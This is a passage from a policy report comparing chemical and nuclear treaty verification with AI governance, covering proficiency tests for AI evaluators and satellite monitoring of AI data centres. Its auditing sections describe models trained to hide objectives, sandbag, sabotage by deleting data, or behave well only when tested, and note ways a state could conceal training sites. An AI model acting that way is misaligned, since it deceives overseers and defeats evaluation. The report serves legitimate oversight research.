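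The OPCW also learns from its routine work. Eleven of its inspections in 2025 were at facilities where states may legally make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, for example to test gas masks or treatments. That year, the Centre for Chemistry and Technology began using an AI-supported system that searches scientific papers, patents and news for useful technology. The centre's staff can test promising equipment before inspectors rely on it. They are also studying how inspectors could use drones and how terrorists could use them to spread chemicals. In January 2026 the first African research fellow arrived at the centre to study biotoxins for six months.

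The CTBTO relies more on outside scientists and invites them to Vienna about every two years. More than 2,000 people took part in its eighth science and technology conference in September 2025, which had over 100 talks. The secretariat also used the event to meet companies that might supply equipment and to advertise jobs, since it must keep replacing its experts.

Some member states once thought the network's data should be used only to detect nuclear tests. They changed their minds after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which the sensors had picked up and which killed more than 200,000 people. The CTBTO now sends data to tsunami warning centres, and in 2025 it made new agreements with Cuba and Peru. Outside researchers can also request particular data for a project and receive them free if the CTBTO approves. Researchers have used the data to study whales, meteors and the climate.

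Bell argued that the CTBTO also benefits from sharing its data with researchers. Whale song is noise to someone looking for a nuclear test, so a researcher who finds a better way to pick it out has also found a better way to remove it, which may reveal smaller explosions. Access is still narrower than open publication, because researchers must apply and explain what the data are for. The OPCW has no close equivalent, since its most interesting data come from confidential inspections and real attacks.

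### The seven-year limit

In July 1999 the OPCW's member states decided that it would be a "non-career organisation" in which staff could normally serve for seven years in total. They did not enforce the limit immediately, because most of the original experts would have had to leave at the same time. Instead, about a seventh of the staff concerned were to leave each year from 2003, and nobody was to stay beyond the limit after the end of 2009 (OPCW, 2003).

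The rule covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services. Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023) explain in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* that it does not apply to support staff. Gordon and Ward Neiman, ambassadors from New Zealand and Panama, had led that year's negotiations on changing the rule.

Supporters of such limits usually argue that they bring in people with recent scientific training and stop officials from becoming entrenched. The limits also free posts for other nationalities, which is important at the OPCW. In 2023 some states blocked a plan to rehire former staff there because they feared it would further disadvantage regions that already had too few posts.

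The limit may also spread expertise, since former inspectors can take what they have learned back to national laboratories. Its effect on independence is less certain. Colleagues may find it harder to pressure officials who have no career to protect in The Hague, but those officials may be reluctant to annoy their home governments if they will soon need jobs at home.

If people leave at an even rate and everyone stays for the full seven years, the average member of staff has served for three and a half. In practice, departures come in waves. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the limit, including 21 team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Their junior colleagues were not fully ready to take over, because they had had fewer inspections to learn from during the pandemic.

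The member states have responded with exceptions:

| Exception | How many | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehired inspectors, since 2014 | Up to 20 per cent of inspector posts | Up to three years, once | 2026 |
| Extended contracts, since 2023 | Up to 10 posts | One year at a time, three at most | After three years |
| Rehired staff, since 2025 | Up to 20 posts | Another seven years, once | 2027 |

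The conference that approved the extensions acknowledged that the rule might limit the secretariat's ability to do its job. An extension also requires excellent work and a need for continuity in a particular task (OPCW, 2023). The proposal to rehire former staff failed that year but passed in March 2025 with more conditions. Former officials must compete with other candidates and should normally have been away for at least three years, though the Director-General can waive the break if operations require it. The OPCW will report every year on how the change affects performance and the geographical balance of the staff (OPCW, 2025).

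The two newer exceptions cover at most 30 posts in a secretariat of almost 500 people, so they can preserve a few critical skills but cannot change the average much. Those skills are more likely to be in running inspections than in chemistry, because the OPCW can recruit good analytical chemists from any of the designated laboratories, while people learn to lead its inspection teams only by working there.

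The secretariat in Vienna also has a seven-year limit for most professional staff, but applies it more flexibly. The CTBTO's *Staff Regulations and Rules for the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023) allow contracts of up to three years, which the secretariat's head can renew. The rule on appointments sets no maximum total length of service and only requires the head to bear in mind the organization's "non-career nature". When the OPCW's members discussed reform in 2023, several pointed to the CTBTO as an example.

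The CTBTO seems able to fill its posts. It had 325 staff at the end of 2025, 13 more than a year before, and on average fewer than 5 per cent of its posts were vacant. These figures don't show how long staff had been there, which matters because an analyst who has read recordings for six years will probably find events that a newcomer would miss.

### Flat budgets and late payments

Both secretariats have had long periods of zero nominal growth, in which the budget stays the same in cash while prices rise. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) describe its budget for 2024 and 2025 as making up for more than ten years of lost purchasing power. The increase came after the secretariat and its auditor warned member states about the rising cost of staff. The budget for 2026 and 2027 was the first since 2018 that members approved by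 consensus, according to Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025).

An approved budget does not help much if the money arrives late. Members should pay within 30 days of being billed. In 2025 so many were late that the OPCW took €3 million from its reserve, and it narrowly avoided taking more in November. The OPCW describes unpaid dues as a "significant risk" in its accounts.

Meanwhile the work is growing. Syria's new government has opened its archives and bases, but says it lacks the money and expertise to deal with what is left of the old weapons programme. More than 100 sites may need a visit. By March 2026, OPCW teams had been to 20 of them and received 34 boxes of documents with more than 50,000 pages. The secretariat has asked for voluntary contributions to help pay for this work. It must also spend €6 million on fences, gates and other protection for its headquarters,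 which a violent group entered in 2021. Arias warned that travel costs and insecurity might prevent the secretariat from completing the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026.

The CTBTO's budget was $139.3 million in 2025 and is the same in 2026. That is about 11 per cent more than in 2015, an increase well below inflation. By the end of 2025 the organization had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with about 94 per cent a year earlier. Roughly $22 million of the 2025 dues remained unpaid.

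The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025) lists 104 states that had paid in full and 20 that had paid in part. The other 63 signatories had apparently paid nothing. A state's attitude to the treaty is a poor guide to whether it pays. China, Egypt, Israel and Russia had all paid in full, although none of them is now a ratifying state. The United States had paid in part. The list gives no amounts, but the American share is so large that it could account for much of the shortfall.

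### Ageing stations

The network's planners expected about three years of preparation before the treaty took effect. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, and some stations have reached the end of their intended life. Engineers have put off replacing major equipment by keeping it running longer than planned, which the CTBTO says cannot continue. In 2025 it had to make 18 urgent purchases for stations with problems, and its staff or contractors travelled to countries including Argentina and Papua New Guinea to repair and maintain others.

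In 2023 the secretariat proposed a two-stage replacement programme, and in 2025 it gave member states costed options for the second stage. One open question is what to do about the auxiliary seismic stations, which some hosts struggle to pay for. For now the secretariat is relying partly on surplus money from 2022 and 2023. Member states could have taken back the full $26.1 million, but they let the secretariat keep $12.4 million, including $9.9 million for the stations.

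This was generous, but a surplus is a poor way to finance equipment that will wear out again. Thirteen states, including France, Germany and Mexico, raised the problem at a meeting on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in May 2025. The full title of their paper, the UN's *Sustaining the International Monitoring System of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban-Treaty Organization* (2025), calls this "a critical step" for the credibility of the moratorium on testing.

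### The Russian stations that fell silent

Stations can also stop sending data for reasons that more funding would not fix. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Two Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna two days later, and two more stopped on 13 August. The CTBTO's head at the time, Lassina Zerbo, said operators had reported communication problems. At least two of the stations were working again within about a week and sent data they had stored.

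Many American officials suspected that Russia had switched the stations off. Foreign analysts might have been able to work out what kind of device had exploded from radioactive particles on the stations' filters. Thomas DiNanno, the US official who in 2026 accused China of a secret nuclear test, had earlier made this argument about one of the stations. He wrote in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO* that the explosion came from a failed test of a nuclear cruise missile, and that the shutdown may have been meant to hide information about the fallout. No public evidence has ruled out a technical fault, though four stations failing within days of an accident does look suspicious.

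Russia replied that it shared the data voluntarily. That is hard to dispute while the treaty is not in force, and it shows how much the network depends on goodwill. The gap in the data did not hide the accident, because other stations in the network had recorded the blast. It also drew far more attention to the accident than a few days of ordinary readings probably would have.

### American objections to the cost

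DiNanno wrote his essay for the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization in Washington, while he was out of government. He put the American contribution at $29 million a year, about a fifth of the CTBTO's budget. He argued that the United States had not ratified the treaty and that the monitoring had done nothing to stop China, Russia and North Korea from building up their arsenals.

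DiNanno also complained of "double billing". The US Defense Department pays to run the American stations in the network, while the CTBTO uses dues from the United States and others to run stations elsewhere. He wanted the United States to pay about 22 per cent of the upkeep of its own stations, in line with its share of the UN budget, and the CTBTO to pay the rest. He thought the CTBTO should also hold governments to account when their stations stopped working.

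The treaty bans explosions and was never going to limit how many warheads a country builds, so the complaint about arsenals is misplaced. The complaint about double billing is more reasonable, because the common budget covers the running costs of most hosts of the main stations, and the United States could fairly ask for the same. However, this would move costs to a budget that is already too small to replace old equipment, and the United States would still pay about a fifth of them.

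In 2015 Oleson asked Bell what countries with their own monitoring systems gained from the CTBTO, and Bell gave the usual reply. He said the United States hosted a small share of the stations but received data from all of them, which would be far more expensive to arrange alone. Other governments also trusted and understood the international data, which helped in diplomacy. Bell was working for the CTBTO at the time, but he had bought such systems for the American government and knew what they cost.

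DiNanno's own department has since provided some support for this reply, by resting its public case against China on a CTBTO recording.

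## Whether AI evaluators could be tested and designated like chemical laboratories

The OPCW relies on outside laboratories for its most important chemical analyses, and it trusts them because it has tested them. An international body could do the same with AI evaluators, the organizations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The body would give evaluators models whose hidden properties it already knew, grade their reports and designate the evaluators that did well. It would not build or evaluate the most capable AI models itself. Governments could accept a designated evaluator's findings about a real model without having to trust the evaluator's home country.

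### Who has proposed something similar

Most proposals for an international AI body have given it a bigger job than designating evaluators. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier ideas for institutions that would set standards, detect unauthorized AI development or certify national regulators. Certifying a regulator is a little like designating a laboratory, but the certifier can't test a regulator by giving it a sample whose contents are already known.

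*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recommends a new treaty organization modelled on the OPCW. It adopts the OPCW's use of inspectors but not its system for grading outside laboratories. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes starting with a research initiative, perhaps within the OECD, instead of a treaty body. The initiative would study how to audit the behaviour of models and would write formal standards for verification.

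The closest proposal for testing evaluators concerns the United States. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss proficiency tests for the licensed evaluators that several American laws and bills provide for, and point out that no body yet accredits these evaluators. An international version would combine such a test with an institution like the OPCW.

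### Models with a planted secret

The nearest counterpart to a spiked soil sample is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden property, which evaluators then have to find. AI researchers call this exercise an auditing game.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early example in 2025. One team trained a model to seek high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the marking, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

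People who have learned the answer cannot play the same game again, so Anthropic next gave the task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42 per cent when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents.

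Testing an evaluator on one model with one hidden behaviour reveals little about the evaluator's general skill. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. These include quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

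An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. Its success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

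AuditBench's marking is much more lenient than the OPCW's. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. A chemical laboratory that named ten compounds to get one right would fail for its false positives. AuditBench also contains no blanks, since every model in it has something to find.

### A test with blanks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a game much more like a proficiency test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they performed worse in an evaluation than they could so that evaluators would underestimate them. A second team had to say which models were sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

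Some of the innocent models had odd but harmless habits. One used too many double negatives, and another occasionally switched languages while reasoning. Like the fuel oil that OPCW organizers once put in a soil sample, these habits served to make it harder to recognize what mattered.

To win, the investigators had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50 per cent confident that any other model was. A referee also scored how clearly their evidence supported each accusation.

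In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internal workings. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three innocent models, and the only model they confidently recommended for release was a sandbagger. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one innocent model, but lost confidence in their one correct accusation, so they classified two of the five correctly. They would have failed both times under the OPCW's rule on false positives.

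Anthropic had a better result with an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two ordinary models. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits classified all five correctly within two hours, with the help of an automated auditor. The automated auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence did not stand out among about 2,100 conversations.

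### How much of the chemical test carries over

Researchers have tried nearly every part of a proficiency test on AI models, though not all in one exercise:

| Part of the chemical test | Counterpart for AI | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Spiked sample | Model with a planted property | All the games above |
| Blank | Model without the property | British game, saboteur test |
| Interfering material | Harmless odd habits | British game |
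| Deadline | Limit on working time | 160 and 80 person-hours in the British game, two hours in the saboteur test |
| Proof in the report | Referee's score for the evidence | British game |
| Penalty for false positives | Limit on suspicion of innocent models | British game |
| Several tests in a row | Fresh models for each round | Not yet |

The missing last part matters because five models are too few to measure skill. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average (2⁵ = 32). An evaluator with a 90 per cent chance of judging each model correctly would get all five right only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). One round could therefore pass a lucky evaluator or fail a good one. The OPCW reduces this problem by looking at a laboratory's last three grades, and an AI body would need either a similar rule or more models in each round.

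Test models are harder to prepare than chemical samples. A chemist knows what is in a spiked sample because someone weighed the chemical and added it. Training a model is less exact, so the organizers must then check that the model has the intended property. In the British game, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points better on some task when given a secret password, which proved that it could do the task. A model that was not sandbagging could score no more than five points below the model it was made from.

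Before using some of AuditBench's smaller models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether each one clearly showed its planted behaviour. Only seven of 13 did. Such checks are necessary because a test using one of the other six might wrongly penalise an evaluator who reported nothing unusual.

Models can also have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove existing quirks from the model they started with, so an investigator might report a real problem that was not on the list of planted faults. If the organizers could confirm that such a fault was real, they could leave it out of the grade, as the OPCW does with impurities in its spiking chemicals.

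AI samples are more convenient in other ways. A model can be copied exactly, so every evaluator in the world could receive the same one at little cost. The organizers could make it by modifying a model that anyone can download, as AuditBench does. But once a sample and its answer are public, the sample is useful only for practice, and the organizers must make a new one.

### What government institutes already test together

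An existing group of governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could run such a test. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

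The network has published three joint tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest, from 2025, which involved every member except the United States. It tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and the United Kingdom led the part on cyberattacks.

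The participants used two AI models to judge whether the agents had acted safely. The models disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, usually by being too lenient. In the cyberattack part, the agents ran into software bugs on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. An evaluator who overlooked the bugs might have underestimated the agents' capabilities.

But this was closer to the Geneva seismologists' worldwide trials. It was not a proficiency test, because nobody knew the right answers about the models in advance and nobody graded the institutes.

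The exercise also did not show which institutes could carry out an evaluation alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each of the three tests also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third test, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them. There is no record that Canada's institute did either, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. A graded test in which each institute had to do all the work would show which of them could do so.

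The network has made more progress on a reporting standard. At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, its members agreed that evaluators should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, but could not agree how flexible a report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's best performance and keeping records. A grader could start from this guidance when deciding what a satisfactory report must contain.

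### New rules on who may evaluate

Lawmakers are creating work for evaluators faster than anyone is learning to test them. Kalkar and colleagues list several American measures:

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | State approval of evaluators, which developers need not use |
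| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | A pilot scheme with up to five approved evaluators |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Proposed | A voluntary licence |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed federal law | Assessments every six months by licensed evaluators |

Illinois requires "qualified professionals" to carry out its audits, so somebody will have to decide who is qualified. California will look for expertise, independence and documented methods. An evaluator can show most of this with documents, and none of the measures, as described by Kalkar and colleagues, requires an evaluator to find a planted fault.

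A proficiency test would be useful even where the law requires no licence, because published grades would help developers and their customers choose an evaluator. The test might matter more there, since there may be no other official check on quality.

Other countries are also beginning to approve evaluators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a certification scheme in Dubai's financial centre and bills in Nigeria and Kenya that would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Self-assessment is still far more common in the countries the paper covers. Of 136 provisions, 90 provide for it and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

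In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation planned to start accrediting private testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). These firms check how businesses use AI, which requires different skills from looking for hidden dangers in a frontier model. The EU's AI Office is still deciding what to require of outside evaluators and asked experts for advice in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

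If each government sets its own standard, a developer may need several evaluators to examine the same model for the same risks. A common test could prevent some of this duplication, even if each government still decided what to do with the results.

### Can anyone test for danger?

A chemist only has to determine whether sarin is present. AI is harder to assess, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue, because the same computers can train medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

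Designating AI evaluators does not require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The OPCW's laboratories identify chemicals and leave judgements about the treaty to others. An evaluator could likewise report that a model deliberately underperforms on tests, or that it completes a certain kind of cyberattack in six attempts out of ten, and governments could decide how much of either to tolerate. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar division of labour in the United States, where lawmakers rather than evaluators would decide which risks call for regulation.

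Evaluators would still need to know what to look for. The chemical convention has agreed lists of substances, but the government institutes have not even settled whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model might cause harm. A short list would be enough to begin with and would make the work easier. When Anthropic told an AI agent which behaviour to test for, the agent's tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. Its agents did far worse when they had to discover an unknown objective.

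A list would leave out some new dangers, as the chemical convention's lists once left out the Novichoks.

### Methods that age within months

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. An AI evaluator's methods might therefore be outdated within a year of its designation.

Evaluation methods can quickly stop working, which is a better reason to test evaluators often than not to test them at all. A proficiency test measures whether an evaluator finds the planted property, whatever method it uses, so falling grades would show that its methods had stopped working. Kane and colleagues give an example of how quickly this can happen. They trained five models with hidden faults and five matching models without them. Ten existing techniques could not tell the two groups apart, but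 a new one could. It briefly retrains a small part of a model and measures how readily the model picks up the suspected fault. The researchers have not yet tried it in a realistic audit.

The test samples would also become outdated. In AuditBench, most of the tools that helped an auditing agent with easier models worsened its results on the models that were hardest to audit. A test body that kept using easier models would give good grades to evaluators who were not ready for newer ones.

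An AI body would therefore have to work much faster than the OPCW has on its biotoxin test. The AI body's member states could approve the general rules and let the staff choose new samples without asking for approval each time.

### Models that behave differently under test

A nerve agent has the same mass spectrum whoever analyses it, but Taylor and colleagues note that AI models can sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated and behave differently. An evaluator might therefore work carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

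The test organizers can plant this problem as well. The British game did so in a simple form, with models that performed badly unless they received the password. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that future tests use saboteur models that detect when they are being tested and behave well until the audit is over. An evaluator that failed to catch such a model would at least learn of this weakness before examining a real one.

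The British game also produced a partial remedy. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the evaluation task restored its full performance. Evaluators could use this method to measure what a model can do without first proving that it was sandbagging. The method was less reliable for identifying sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging.

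Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that a planted habit may be easier to undo than one a model develops by itself, which makes this objection harder to answer than the first two. Chemists can spike a sample with the same molecule a weapon contains, but nobody can yet show that a planted deception is a good copy of a natural one. A high grade would be evidence that an evaluator can detect the kinds of concealment researchers know how to create, but weaker evidence that it can detect other kinds.

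### Who lets the evaluator in

Unlike OPCW inspectors, AI evaluators have no treaty right of entry and mostly depend on an invitation from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what is evaluated, who evaluates it, who pays and what the public learns. Some evaluators have had too little information about a model, or very little time to test it.

An evaluator's access to a model affects its results as well as its independence. The British investigators caught one of the sandbaggers only after they could retrain it. Anthropic's agents relied on tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data to find the hidden objective. A designated evaluator that could only converse with a model would be like a good laboratory with a sample too small to analyse.

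In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Because the companies grant this access voluntarily, they can also withdraw it. Anthropic has since set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements about publishing the evaluators' findings have already begun.

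Designation cannot secure access for evaluators, because only a law or a treaty can oblige a company to grant it. But designation could make such a law easier to pass, since companies have good reason to refuse access to evaluators whose competence and discretion nobody has checked. The international body could also choose which designated evaluator examined which model, much as the OPCW chooses its laboratories, so developers could not pick the most lenient one.

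The body could also write minimum conditions into its rules. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls for enough time and computing power, freedom to choose methods, and at least the ability to put any question to the model. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight African evaluations they could compare with this standard documented all of its conditions. An evaluator in a poorer country may depend on a developer or a foreign institute for both computing power and the model itself, so a test formally open to everyone could still favour rich countries, as the OPCW's test does.

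### Salaries no treaty body can match

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service already drives experienced people away. An AI treaty body would probably fail to recruit the best evaluators.

A body that only tested evaluators would need far fewer such people. AI evaluators could take turns preparing the samples and grading the answers, as the OPCW's designated laboratories do, while a small permanent staff organized the rounds and settled disputes. The staff would still need to understand the work well enough to notice a bad sample or an unfair grade. Automated auditors could do some of this work, though the saboteur test suggests that a person still has to check what they find.

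The shortage of evaluators is a more serious obstacle than the salaries of the body's own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier models, in a handful of non-profit organizations and government institutes. With so few evaluators, the people who prepared the samples would often know the people they were testing. Many evaluators would also have ties to a developer. For example, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, co-authored the company's 2025 experiment, its follow-up, AuditBench, the British sandbagging game and the saboteur test.

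It would help if evaluators from rival countries graded one another, as the OPCW's laboratories do, but they could not yet do so through the government network because China is not a member. There may be some Chinese interest, since the risk framework of Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, mentions third-party auditing.

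## Whether large AI development could be monitored like nuclear tests

An AI evaluator can examine only a model that somebody admits to having. Detecting a powerful model that a government or company is training in secret is closer to the CTBTO's task. An underground nuclear test sends out seismic waves that can be detected in other countries whether or not the tester cooperates. AI development could be monitored in the same way only if training a large model also had effects that could be detected from abroad.

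In AI development, the closest counterpart to the seismic waves from a nuclear test is heat. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat that has to leave the building. But the chips also give off heat when they answer customers' questions with an existing model, so heat doesn't distinguish training from ordinary use the way seismic recordings distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

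Proposals for an AI treaty usually limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because outsiders might be able to check it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect banned training runs or data centres. The table groups the main ones by the kind of evidence they produce.

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it misses | Maturity in 2026 | Host state's consent |
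|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power | Where large sites are and roughly how big | What the chips are doing, and small or hidden sites | Private researchers use it routinely | Not needed for satellite images |
| Chip sales and inventories | How many chips a country could have | Smuggled or stockpiled chips | Private estimates of sales | Needed for a full count |
| Records kept by chips or data centres | How declared chips were used | Undeclared chips | Mostly research | Needed |
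| On-site checks | Whether a site matches its declaration | Sites nobody suspects | Proven for nuclear and chemical sites, not for AI | Needed |

### Measuring a data centre from above

The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for 96 AI data centres, and its work is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. Cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

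The researchers count the cooling units and fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They calculate

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

where IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. On one building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they found seven cooling towers with two large fans each, which gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit that stated the flow of cooling water implied almost exactly the same figure.

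To estimate a facility's computing capacity from its power, the researchers need to know which chips it contains. If nobody has disclosed this, they assume the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier. They give the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work.

Epoch expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That compares well with the fivefold spread in yield estimates for North Korea's 2017 test. However, Epoch adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the sites it used to check the model, so the real error may be larger. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

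The method needs nobody's consent, but it works best in open countries such as the United States, where local governments publish permits and companies announce their plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch does not explain in detail how it analyses the images. Other researchers may therefore find it hard to repeat Epoch's work exactly.

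### Colossus 2 and Horinger

The largest known AI data centre by computing capacity is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. In September 2025 Epoch AI's researchers counted 121 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. That is close to the 210 megawatts that SpaceX's stock market filing gave for the first group of servers, according to Epoch's *Colossus 2*. The site has since grown to an estimated 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimates differ even for this well-documented site, and its *Trends in AI* puts the capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 35 per cent more.

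Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case because the company discloses less. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch studied the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The researchers excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with a total capacity of 286 megawatts.

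They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed fans with coloured "ghosts", a sign that the fans were turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings appeared to be running, with 170 megawatts between them, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

The images could not show which chips were inside, so the researchers used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C has about 76 per cent of the computing power of an H100, so the newer chips account for nearly 80,000 of the estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

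| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Power in operation | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 1,180 | About 480 |

Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work with the same electricity. An estimate based on heat alone would overstate Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of about two and a half.

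### What heat cannot reveal

Neither figure shows what a site is used for. AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that one site may run many jobs at once. Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and a satellite can't show whether they are sharing it or one of them is using most of it for a single training run.

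Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites below about 100 megawatts are especially hard to find.

A 100-megawatt site with Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power would hold almost 120,000 H100-equivalents. If they ran at a third of their top speed for 100 days, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Wasil, Reed and their co-authors put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ operations, so a cheat could perform more than 60 times as many at a site that Epoch might overlook.

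A government that wanted to hide a larger site could put it underground, pump the heat into a lake or build it inside a power station. An AI treaty could partly address this by forbidding states to hide cooling equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted seven bans on concealment in earlier bilateral arms control treaties.

Satellites do have one advantage over seismometers. They can give advance warning, while a seismometer records a nuclear test only after it has happened. Land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023, and the first building was not running until June 2025.

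### Counting the chips

Another approach is to follow chips from the factory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that tracking new chips would be fairly easy because a few factories make almost all the advanced ones and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and machinery. The regime it describes would send new chips only to monitored data centres and move existing ones there too.

Chips already sold are harder to track. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips. Most computing capacity is still in large data centres, but the agreement could fail even with 95 per cent of the world's chips on a register if the rest were enough for one dangerous training run.

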